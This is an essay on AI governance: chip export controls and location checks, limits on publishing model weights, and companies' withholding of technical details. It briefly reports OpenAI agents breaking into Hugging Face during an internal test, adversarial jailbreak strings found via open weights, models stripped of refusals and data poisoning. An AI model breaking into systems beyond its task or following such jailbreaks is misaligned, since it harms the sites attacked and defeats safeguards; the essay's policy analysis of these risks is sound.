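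Those figures cover open models from any country. Epoch estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models, open or closed, had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Public tests may understate the lag of developers who train with those tests in mind, and even the newest of these estimates is nearly a year old. The estimates suggest that the controls have not kept Chinese or open models years behind. Without the controls, the lag might have been shorter or nonexistent.

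### Who gets to buy and rent

The November rule favours American companies. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion to China. But it exempts chips for companies headquartered in the United States, as long as the supplier reports the transaction, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American cloud company can therefore install chips in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor would need.

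This is the best documented of the five harms, though its size is unknown because the rule took effect only on 19 November. AIAIAI.FYI cites a SemiAnalysis count of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since then. The delayed business may still go ahead, and nobody has shown how much of the cancelled business went to American companies. The United States already had an enormous lead in computing power before the rule existed.

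Some controls could spread chips more widely within the United States. Companies that sell H200s to China must show that the sales don't reduce supply for American customers, and the volume may not exceed half of what they ship for use in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). If chips are scarce, these rules help American start-ups and universities as well as the largest firms, but they don't protect supply for a university in Brazil.

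### What a location check reveals

One way to locate a chip is to time its replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply that only it could have signed. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending its message, the signal travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. It cannot be in Shanghai, which is nearly 4,000 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may be congested.

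A check like this shows roughly where a chip is, but not what its owner is computing. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March version of the bill did not require such a check, because Commerce could choose periodic inspections instead. She objects that an owner could hide the evidence before an expected visit. She wants surprise inspections, which would be stricter but more intrusive.

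Complying with the remote-access rule involves collecting more personal information than a location check would. Exporters are expected to keep records of how a foreign data centre screens its customers, including whether Chinese interests indirectly own or control them. If the data centre cannot or will not explain its screening, the exporter is expected to treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before the sale. Even ordinary customers may therefore have to disclose who owns them to rent computing power.

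Nvidia's industry group told Congress in March 2026 that chip tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet three months earlier, Nvidia had confirmed building software that could show which country a chip was in. Representative Bill Foster, who supports the chip-tracking bill, says Nvidia staff privately told him they could meet its requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. On 30 November, it announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to use the software so that the Commerce Department could audit them. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

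Tracking could also reinforce China's move to its own chips. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed location checks, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any hidden means of access. Beijing already wanted companies to buy domestic chips, so the proposal may mainly have helped it justify that policy.

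### Who profits from looser or tighter controls

Nvidia has an interest in selling to China. Senator Jim Banks says it spent $5 million lobbying against his bill to give American buyers first claim on AI chips, which Congress dropped from last year's defence package. Nvidia also gave $25 million to Trump's ballroom project a couple of months before he allowed H200 sales, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. Trump holds Nvidia shares worth millions of dollars, though the White House says outside institutions manage them independently. The timing of the donation is a reason for suspicion, but it does not prove that Trump allowed the sales because of it.

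American AI labs and cloud companies stand to gain from strict controls. Chinese open models compete with their paid services, and chips that cannot be sold to China remain available to American buyers. Microsoft publicly supported Banks's bill, and Anthropic has long argued for tighter controls. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei wrote that the controls could decide whether China matched the United States in the most powerful AI, and said he was leaving aside whether DeepSeek threatened companies like Anthropic. The security argument may be right, but Anthropic would benefit from a rule that slows its competitors even if that argument is wrong.

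Both sides also make claims that are hard for outsiders to check. Nvidia said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling, but its chief executive has now conceded that it happens. Anthropic's accusation that foreign laboratories copied its models through distillation rests largely on its own account records, so it deserves similar caution until someone independent has examined them.

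## Limits on releasing model weights

Chip controls restrict who can train a frontier model, while limits on releasing weights apply later, when a developer wants to give away the finished model. Supporters point out that anyone who downloads a model can remove its safety training, and that the developer can't see or stop what happens next. Critics answer that the limits would leave the best AI to a few companies and governments, reduce outside scrutiny and give customers less leverage over their suppliers.

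### What governments have proposed, and what is in force

The strictest proposal would ban developers from publishing a model above a set level of capability, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer systems. A milder one would let the government test each powerful model before release. A liability rule would let developers publish freely, but they might have to pay if someone later misused the model. American lawmakers mostly propose limits on the use of foreign models, because American law cannot easily stop a foreign company from posting a model online.

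As of December 2026, the United States, the European Union and China have no general ban on publishing the weights of models above a certain capability level. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to test them, whether or not they publish the weights. Developers don't need the European Commission's permission to publish, but the Commission can tell them to withdraw a dangerous model.

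The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced on 10 November, would come closer to requiring permission. It would give the National Security Agency 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a powerful model before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have let the state sue a developer that failed to take reasonable care if its model, or a lightly modified copy, caused a catastrophe. In November 2026 a business leaders' group, Leadership Now Project, called for AI liability rules in general, as Lau and colleagues report.

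Of the rules in force, a Chinese one comes closest to a limit on weights. On 16 October two ministries proposed requiring an export licence for the weights and other core technology of certain large models, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The licence would apply to a model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters or ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explains that the licence rule was still a draft in mid-November, but since 16 October exporters have had to register any listed technology before sending it abroad.

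The Chinese commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Its draft export rule exempts technology that is already public, and open-source releases might qualify for automatic licences. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether that will mean a little extra paperwork or real control over open models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counted four Chinese models above the parameter limit and none above the compute limit. It also points out that companies now have a reason to publish their largest models before the rule becomes final. If they do, a rule meant partly to prevent misuse will have sped up the public release of powerful models.

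The United States restricts only the use of some models. In October the Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek's technology from the computer systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The No Adversarial AI Act, which has not passed, would extend the ban to every model from a foreign adversary. In November two House committee chairmen recommended also banning Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure (Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*). The administration has discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. A private American company can still download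 and run DeepSeek's models.

### Howard's argument that control is the greater danger

Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, makes the best-known case that such controls could do more harm than the misuse they prevent. Howard is an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai. He was writing against proposals to license the development of frontier models, but his argument applies just as well to limits on release:

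1. A general-purpose model can help with almost any task, so nobody can guarantee that it will never help someone do harm. A computer maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use its machines to send a blackmail threat either.
2. The only sure way to prevent misuse is therefore to keep the weights from the public and offer a restricted service, such as a chatbot.
3. People with the full model can retrain it, study its internals and use it to build better ones. If AI becomes extremely powerful, they will have an enormous advantage over everyone who has only the chatbot.
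4. Anyone who wants power will then try to get the weights. Governments and large companies can train their own models, criminals can steal a copy, and ambitious people can work their way to the top of the organisations that have one.
5. The most powerful technology ends up with the rich and the unscrupulous. Historically, Howard says, such imbalances have led to violence and the subjugation of whole societies.

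Howard concludes that lawmakers should avoid "a cure which is worse than the disease". He would regulate harmful uses instead, for example by requiring safety checks before anyone connects an AI system to a chemical laboratory. He would also give everyone the full models, so that the many people who want to protect others can use them against the few who don't.

Publishing weights would correct the imbalance less than the third step implies. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 2 terabytes, so loading it takes at least 25 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At the price assumed earlier, $2 per chip per hour, a small firm could rent those chips for $50 an hour. But it could not rent the many thousands of chips needed to train the model's successor, so the largest companies would keep most of their lead.

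The argument also depends on whether protection is easier than attack. In software it often is, because one volunteer can find a flaw and the repair then protects millions of users. Protection is harder in biology, where a single person with a dangerous virus could start a pandemic, and a million well-meaning people with the same model might need months to make and distribute a vaccine. So Howard's case for openness is much stronger for hacking than for biological weapons.

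During an internal test, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. This undercuts his claim that only using a model, not developing it, can cause harm. It also weakens the case for regulating only deployed products, though not the case against concentrated power.

### Research, scrutiny and prices

Researchers need weights for some kinds of safety work. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of open models to find strings of apparent nonsense that made the models comply with harmful requests. Many of the same strings worked on closed chatbots, including ChatGPT. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations, also generally needs the weights.

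Open models also let outsiders repeat an experiment years later. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that companies regularly retire closed models, after which outsiders can no longer check earlier results. To find out whether a model amplifies the bias in its training data, though, a researcher also needs the data, which most developers of open models do not release.

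A developer could give weights to a few approved researchers instead of publishing them. That would preserve some of this research, but the company would choose who examined its model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that open release also lets regulators, civil society and other developers check a company's claims against what its model does. Their framework comes partly from Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models also known as Zhipu, so they have an interest in that conclusion. They still describe the risks fully, and they want pre-release tests to trigger precautions at lower levels of capability for open models than for closed ones.

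The effect on customers is easier to measure. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises a congressional investigation which found that American models can cost up to 30 times more per token than Chinese ones. In August 2026, 60 per cent of the tokens used by Americans on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. This figure may overstate the use of open models, because large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, or understate it, because it excludes everyone who runs an open model on their own machines.

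A cheap alternative helps even a customer who never switches. Suppose a company pays $300,000 a year for a closed model, and an open one could do the same work for $10,000, the largest difference the investigation found. If switching costs $90,000 in testing and new software, the company would spend $100,000 in the first year. To keep the customer, the supplier has to cut its price to about $100,000. If a ban removes the open model, the supplier can go on charging $300,000 until another competitor appears.

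Start-ups have made this argument themselves. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites a July 2026 letter in which the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies warned that denying start-ups foreign models would "entrench incumbents". They reported that nearly half the founders in a survey used open-weight models in their products.

The low prices may not last. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which ran the investigation with the House select committee on China, says that Chinese developers are making heavy losses with state support and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Customers who stop depending on OpenAI could come to depend on a Chinese company instead. They would still have the versions they had downloaded, but newer ones might cost more or be unavailable.

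Both sides of the lobbying have commercial reasons for their positions. Microsoft, which signed an industry letter against restrictions, sells access to open models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, which undercut their prices. OpenAI later signed the industry letter too. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, says the American companies have both real safety concerns and "commercial anxiety".

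### How to measure what an open model adds

A model can help criminals do things they could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues therefore propose a six-step test of marginal risk. An analyst names the threat, describes how bad it already is without open models, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make it worse, assesses how easily new defences could counter the added risk, and states what remains uncertain.

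How much risk an open-weight model adds depends on what it is compared with. In an invented example, a gang attacks 100 hospitals and breaks into 10 using search engines and free hacking tools. It would break into 13 with the help of a closed model that refuses some requests and bans some accounts, and into 20 with an open-weight model. The open model adds 10 break-ins compared with search engines but only 7 compared with the closed model. If hospitals also used the open model to find and repair their own flaws, and the gang broke into only 12, the open model would add 2 compared with search engines. A fair comparison with the closed model would also have to count the hospitals' use of the closed model.

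Kapoor and colleagues analyzed the use of AI to find software flaws and judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. Several of their answers have since changed.

| Step | Answer in early 2024 | Change by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, use AI to find flaws | Some models can also write complete attack programs |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have free tools for finding and exploiting flaws | Closed models have become much better at it too |
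| Existing defences | Layers of security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Some defenders have special access to stronger closed models |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Reported break-ins at South Korean banks with the help of one |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can use AI as well | Hugging Face used an open model to investigate its own breach |
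| Main assumption | Defenders will keep better tools than attackers | Less certain, since attackers can download models close to the frontier |

Attackers can use a search engine to find published software flaws, but finding a new flaw and writing a program to exploit it used to take rare skill. In September 2026 an American AI company reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete attack programs by itself, about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which its developer had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If that is right, the model gives attackers much more than a search engine does. However, the claim comes from a competitor of Zhipu. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber operations, but that ranking does not confirm the comparison with Mythos.

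Closed models can do the same work, so how much risk open weights add depends on how well the closed models' safeguards work. Those safeguards are imperfect, as Amazon showed with Fable 5. But when Anthropic found in September 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations, it could at least close the accounts. Zhipu can't cut off a hacker who runs its model on rented chips.

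Comparing each new model only with the last open one can miss risk that accumulates as many companies publish models. If each release is only slightly more dangerous than the one before, the test will show little marginal risk every time, but ten releases that each add 2 break-ins add 20 in total. A regulator would need to compare each new model with a fixed starting point as well as with its predecessor.

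Kapoor and colleagues reviewed studies of seven kinds of misuse and found that only one was complete enough to show whether open models added risk. They note that their test for added risk does not weigh that risk against the benefits of openness or account for dangers nobody has thought of. The test can show that a particular fear lacks evidence, but it is not enough on its own to settle whether a model should be published.

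### Misuse of models that no longer refuse

Open models have already caused one kind of harm on a large scale, as people use open image generators to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. The problem is older than these generators, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images with earlier techniques. But Kapoor and colleagues found that open models add considerable risk, because people with no skill can now make pictures of a particular person. Many of these models run on a laptop, so it is too late to keep them from the public. Kapoor and colleagues think it is more feasible to act against specially adapted models and the sites that spread the pictures.

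Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026) reported that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 language models that people had deliberately modified to stop refusing harmful requests, up from about 600 in 2024. The practice is therefore common, but the count doesn't measure how much harm resulted, because it covers uploads rather than users or crimes, and several uploads can be versions of the same model.

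Removing refusals adds no new knowledge to a model. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that the modified models answer questions they would previously have declined, and that perhaps nobody has checked those answers for accuracy. Some people defend the models as useful for security research. Flick finds this plausible but doubts that the benefit outweighs the harm. Retraining a model on harmless data can also sometimes erode its refusals by accident, as Tse and colleagues note.

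The most serious reported case is a series of break-ins at large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. The attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee. The reports are evidence of misuse, but they don't show how much the open model contributed. A skilled attacker might have succeeded with older tools, or by using a closed model under a false name.

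Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and retraining these models takes expertise and computing power. But the $50 an hour calculated above would deter few criminal gangs, and the House committee says that removing the safeguards costs a few thousand dollars. The expertise required may be a greater obstacle than the cost.

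### Why nobody can take weights back

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide within seven hours of receiving the government's letter. If it had published the weights, the order would have had no effect on anyone who had already downloaded them. Meta tried to limit its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, but someone posted the weights online about a week later and other people copied them. Under the FRONTIER Act's suspension power, the government could make a developer stop offering an open model for 45 days, but people who already had copies could keep using them.

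Flaws are also harder to fix in an open model. A company can fix a closed model for every customer at once, but the developer of an open model can only publish a new version and hope that people adopt it. Criminals will keep the old version if the flaw is useful to them.

A developer that is unsure about a danger has more reason to wait before publishing weights than before starting a closed service, because published weights cannot be recalled. Suppose an open release is worth $40 million a month to its users but has a 1 per cent chance of letting criminals do $10 billion of damage, an expected loss of $100 million. If two months of testing would reliably reveal the danger, waiting would be worthwhile, since it would cost users $80 million and avoid the expected $100 million loss. If criminals could already do the same damage with another open model, waiting would still cost $80 million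 but would not prevent any damage. The developer would gain less from waiting with a closed model, because it could start selling at once and withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble.

The permanence of released weights helps honest users. Legion, the start-up that sued over Fable 5, lost access to the model overnight, which could not have happened if it had run a copy on its own machines. Howard adds that restrictions may be impossible to reverse too, because the companies that gain power from them will defend them. That is a reason to give any restriction an expiry date. Even without one, a legislature can repeal a law, but nobody can recall a file from thousands of unknown computers.

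### The American government's advice of 2024

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for a government report on whether to restrict open weights. In July 2024, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended that the government watch for risks but not restrict the weights of "currently available systems" (NTIA 2024). In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA also recommended that the government keep the option of restricting certain classes of weights later.

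NTIA preferred to collect better evidence before deciding on restrictions because "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). It did not find that open models were safe. It also warned that its report offered little insight into future models, and that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might come too late to be useful.

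The government has followed the main recommendation and, two and a half years later, still lets developers publish weights freely. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to the company, but the government has not banned private use of Chinese models. The advice is now a less reliable guide to risk because it was about the models of 2024. As recently as the summer of 2026, The Decoder reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was far behind leading Western models on tests of hacking ability. The claim about Zhipu's model came only weeks later.

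The monitoring that NTIA wanted is also incomplete. NIST tests some Chinese models, but the House committee found that much of American companies' use of them is hard to track. NTIA did not claim in its 2024 report that open weights add little risk, so citing the report today as evidence for that misrepresents it.

### Have limits concentrated the market?

Limits on releasing weights have not yet produced the concentration that Howard and the start-ups fear, mainly because almost none have been in force. The American ban on DeepSeek covers federal civilian agencies and does not restrict the private market. China's registration requirement took effect in mid-October, and the three most popular models on OpenRouter that month were all Chinese. But customers were using models that were already public, so the rankings don't show whether the requirement will discourage new releases.

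Only a few companies were building the most advanced models before any of these rules existed, because training costs so much. Kapoor and colleagues expect open weights to help competition among companies that build products on AI models, but not among the suppliers of chips and computing power. A ban on releasing weights would therefore probably hurt start-ups that build on other companies' models the most, and remove some of the leading laboratories' cheapest competitors.

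China's licence rule may provide the first real test. Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, well above the proposed limit. If Beijing refuses to license these models and their weights stay unpublished, economists could check whether OpenAI and Anthropic raise their prices and whether start-ups that relied on Chinese models close. American companies would then bear the cost of a limit imposed by China rather than by their own government.

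## Withholding technical details on safety grounds

A company can withhold a model's weights and still explain how it built and tested the model, and what data it used. The leading laboratories explained much of this until about 2022. They now explain far less, and some give safety as a reason. Critics reply that this secrecy mainly protects the companies and hides the evidence people need to find bias, bad working conditions or poor safety tests.

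### What secrecy could prevent

Some technical details would help criminals. A company testing whether a model can guide someone through making a virus may need expert questions with correct answers, and those answers would help anyone trying to make one. The exact wording of a jailbreak is just as sensitive until the company has blocked it. In both cases the company can publish the test score and withhold the dangerous material.

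A broader argument for withholding details is that laboratories are racing each other. If one of them publishes a cheaper way to train models, its rivals can copy the method, and the publisher loses a lead it might have used for extra testing. This argument applies to almost everything a laboratory knows about training. A company would want the same secrecy to protect its profits, so outsiders cannot infer the motive from the secrecy alone.

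### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but held back the larger versions. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the company feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. It released the 124-million-parameter version immediately, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. OpenAI said in August that misuse of the third version, or a worrying result from a research partner, could still change its release plan.

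Some researchers called the decision a smart precaution and others called it a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative.

OpenAI used the nine months to study the risk. Its staff watched public forums where people organise disinformation and harassment, and found talk of misuse and a few explicit plans, but no sign that anyone had carried them out. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the talk, which had declined by mid-May, to press coverage of the announcement, so the warning itself may have given some people the idea.

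Four research institutions also got access to the model. One, the Middlebury Institute, trained it to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, which showed that it could be misused. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of its text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million-parameter version 6.72, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

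That result doesn't show that the delay prevented misuse. The smaller version, which was nearly as convincing, had been public since August, and students at Brown University had built and published a similar model. The delay gave researchers time to prepare, but Solaiman and colleagues conceded that motivated people could reproduce the work whatever OpenAI did. The delay caused outsiders few problems, because OpenAI explained its reasons, set a schedule and kept to it.

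### What OpenAI left out about GPT-4

OpenAI set no such schedule when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. OpenAI said it planned to share more details with additional third parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

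OpenAI had disclosed much more about GPT-3 three years earlier. Its paper reported the number of parameters (N), 175 billion, and the number of training tokens (D), 300 billion. Anyone could use the formula C = 6ND to work out that training took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations, whereas outsiders can only guess the figure for GPT-4.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that week that competition was still a more important reason than safety for withholding technical details, though he expected that to change.

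Yet while OpenAI disclosed less about how it had made GPT-4, it published more about the model's dangers than it had about those of any earlier model. It released GPT-4 with a *system card*, a document that describes a model's risks and how the developer tested for them. OpenAI had recruited more than 50 outside experts to look for harmful behaviour.

### What outsiders can no longer check

Deepak P. distinguishes three things a developer could reveal: the code and training data, the goals built into the system, and the reasons for each decision. He thinks people in the safety debate ask for hardly any of this. President Biden's 2023 order, for example, required developers to share safety results with the government rather than the public. Telling the government may be enough to deal with a weapons risk, but it does not help a rejected job applicant who suspects discrimination.

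A researcher can show that a hiring model favours men by asking it to rank a thousand invented applicants. But without the training data, she can't easily tell whether the bias came from old hiring records, text on the web or the workers who rated the model's answers. People outside the company also can't check how much it paid those workers, or how much electricity and water the training used.

Secrecy also weakens safety claims. Suppose a company reports that its model refused 95 of 100 harmful requests. If 80 of those requests had also appeared in its safety training, and the model refused all 80, then it refused only 15 of the 20 new ones, and that 75 per cent rate is the figure that matters to the public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 companies and found that none adequately disclosed how much its tests of ability overlapped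 with its training data. Only IBM published a risk test in enough detail for outsiders to repeat it.

### How the Transparency Index scores companies

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions about what a company has made public, each worth one point. Two researchers score every answer separately, and in 2025 they agreed 89 per cent of the time. They settle disagreements by discussion, and each company can then correct its results. Companies earn points for disclosure, not good conduct, so a company that admitted paying its data workers badly could still earn a point for saying so.

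The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 41 in December 2025. Both the rise and the fall were probably smaller than they look. In 2024, companies began submitting their own reports, in which they published new information. In 2025, only seven companies submitted reports, so the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. They also replaced 55 of the 100 questions and tightened others. Stanford HAI also warns about the change in criteria.

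Direct comparisons are more reliable, and several companies did stop disclosing things they had disclosed before. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the training compute, energy use and carbon emissions of its earlier model but none of these for its new one. IBM, however, became more open, and its score rose from 64 to 95.

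The table lists the six main topics with the lowest scores, followed by two of the highest-scoring ones for comparison.

| Topic | Average score in 2025 | What the questions cover |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% | Size, languages, subjects, outside access |
| Usage | 25% | How much people use the model, where and for what |
| Compute | 26% | Hardware, energy, water, carbon emissions |
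| Impact | 29% | Which products, businesses and governments use the model |
| Sources of the data | 31% | Websites, licences, workers' pay and conditions |
| Risks | 32% | Dangers considered, test results, outside testers |
| Release | 69% | Terms of use, record of changes, risk limits |
| Protection for products built on the model | 75% | Safeguards and advice for business customers |

### Hazardous details or awkward ones?

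Safety does not appear to explain most of the secrecy, because companies often disclose information that could help attackers while withholding harmless details. Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their weights from theft, which is among the more sensitive subjects on the list. But only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much energy and water their training runs used. Ten companies published none of the main environmental figures, although these would be unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

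Anthropic's own explanations also suggest a commercial motive for withholding details. For 27 of the 100 questions, it said the information was proprietary and withheld "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Anthropic warns about AI's dangers more than most of its rivals, so it could easily have cited safety instead.

Google did cite security for some items. It argued that describing its training data could invite *data poisoning*, in which an attacker plants harmful text on websites that a developer is likely to copy. That danger is real and is a good reason not to publish a precise list of sources in advance, but it doesn't justify concealing the mix of languages or the pay of data workers.

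Google also argued that figures for compute, parameters and data could together reveal its approach to competitors and help "bad actors" reverse-engineer its models. Any two of these figures do reveal the third. If a company discloses 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations and 400 billion parameters, anyone can use C = 6ND to work out that it trained on 15 trillion tokens. But repeating that training run would cost about $50 million at the prices assumed earlier, which a hostile government could afford but few criminals could. Google's competitors are therefore best placed to use the figures.

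Companies also have legal reasons to withhold details. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors, and a company that lists the sources of its training data may give future plaintiffs evidence. Reports about a model's risks can also be used in court, and Wan and colleagues think this may help explain why companies disclose less about risks than about abilities.

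Anthropic has not said how often its new Fable 5 filter flags harmless requests. Safety doesn't explain this, because the figure would do little to help an attacker, and customers would find it very useful.

### Testers who risk their accounts

Outsiders can make up for some of this secrecy by testing the finished product, but companies' rules against misuse make this harder. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will explain how to make a bomb has to ask it. The company's monitoring software may mistake her for a criminal and close her account. The terms of use can also expose her to a lawsuit.

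Shayne Longpre and colleagues argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that such rules discourage good-faith research. They propose two protections, and more than 100 researchers and other specialists signed a letter supporting the proposal. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company promises not to sue people who test its models responsibly and report what they find under its disclosure policy. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it also protects them from losing their accounts, for example by letting universities vouch for researchers or by giving suspended users an independent appeal.

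This form of secrecy has the clearest link to a safety measure of those discussed here, because companies monitor users partly to stop dangerous requests. Longpre and colleagues document researchers' fears and some suspensions, but nobody has counted the studies that never took place. Companies can also suspend users to avoid embarrassment. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he posted near-copies of film stills that its image generator had produced, as he and Gary Marcus described in IEEE Spectrum in 2024.

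One objection is that criminals would pose as researchers. Vetting by universities would stop most of them but would also exclude independent testers like Southen, so the appeals process matters too.

Some companies instead give researchers free or special access. This reduces the cost of testing, but testers who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish unfavorable findings. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access to a new model, so that testers need not fear losing it. New laws could make independent testing harder if lawmakers overlook it. Guha and colleagues warn that compulsory registration of models, which is meant to inform the government, may undermine independent evaluation.

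### Disclosures that safety rules created

Safety concerns have also made companies publish things they might otherwise have kept private, such as system cards and safety frameworks. In a safety framework, a company states what level of danger would make it add safeguards or delay a release. By 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the index had published such limits.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment for each new frontier model and to say how far outsiders took part in it. A developer may redact trade secrets and details whose release would endanger security or the public. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

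The EU requires more disclosure, but much of it goes to officials. Its code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, has them document details such as a model's design and energy use for regulators, but only encourages them to consider publishing the information. The main exception is a summary of training data, which the Act itself requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish. The official template asks for the most heavily used web domains, so the summary covers part of the area where the index found the least openness.

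It is too early to measure the effect. The Commission could impose penalties only from August 2026, and the third edition of the index was still the latest in October, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Companies that had signed the code, at least in part, scored 11 points higher on average than those that had not, but Wan and colleagues doubt that the code caused this, because the code appeared when their work was half finished. They expect the data summaries to raise future scores. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, also helped to write the code.

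The limited evidence from 2026 suggests that training data remain largely secret. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Some of the developers may still comply with European law, which requires much less disclosure.

### Would competition have produced the same secrecy?

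The best evidence that safety played a real part is OpenAI's 2018 charter. In it, before OpenAI had a commercial product, the company said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much it published. Its release of GPT-2 the next year fit that prediction. The models have also become more dangerous since then, so even a company that cared only about safety would probably publish less about them now.

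But companies with very different attitudes to safety withhold the same kinds of information. On the 34 questions about data, compute and other ingredients, Anthropic and OpenAI scored no more than 3 points each. Midjourney and Mistral, which say much less about catastrophic risk, scored none. Mistral's total fell from 55 in 2024 to 18 in 2025, when the model assessed was a closed commercial one instead of an open-weight one. AI21 Labs has stopped disclosing its energy use, and fear of catastrophe is unlikely to be the reason, because it trained its earlier model with 6 × 10²³ operations, about a seventeenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

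Developers with less to lose commercially can be far more open. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code. IBM earned every point for data and compute, and disclosed that its model had cost about $10 million. Both cases show that developers can collect and publish this information if they want to. They don't prove that a frontier laboratory could safely do the same, since these models are less capable than the leading ones.

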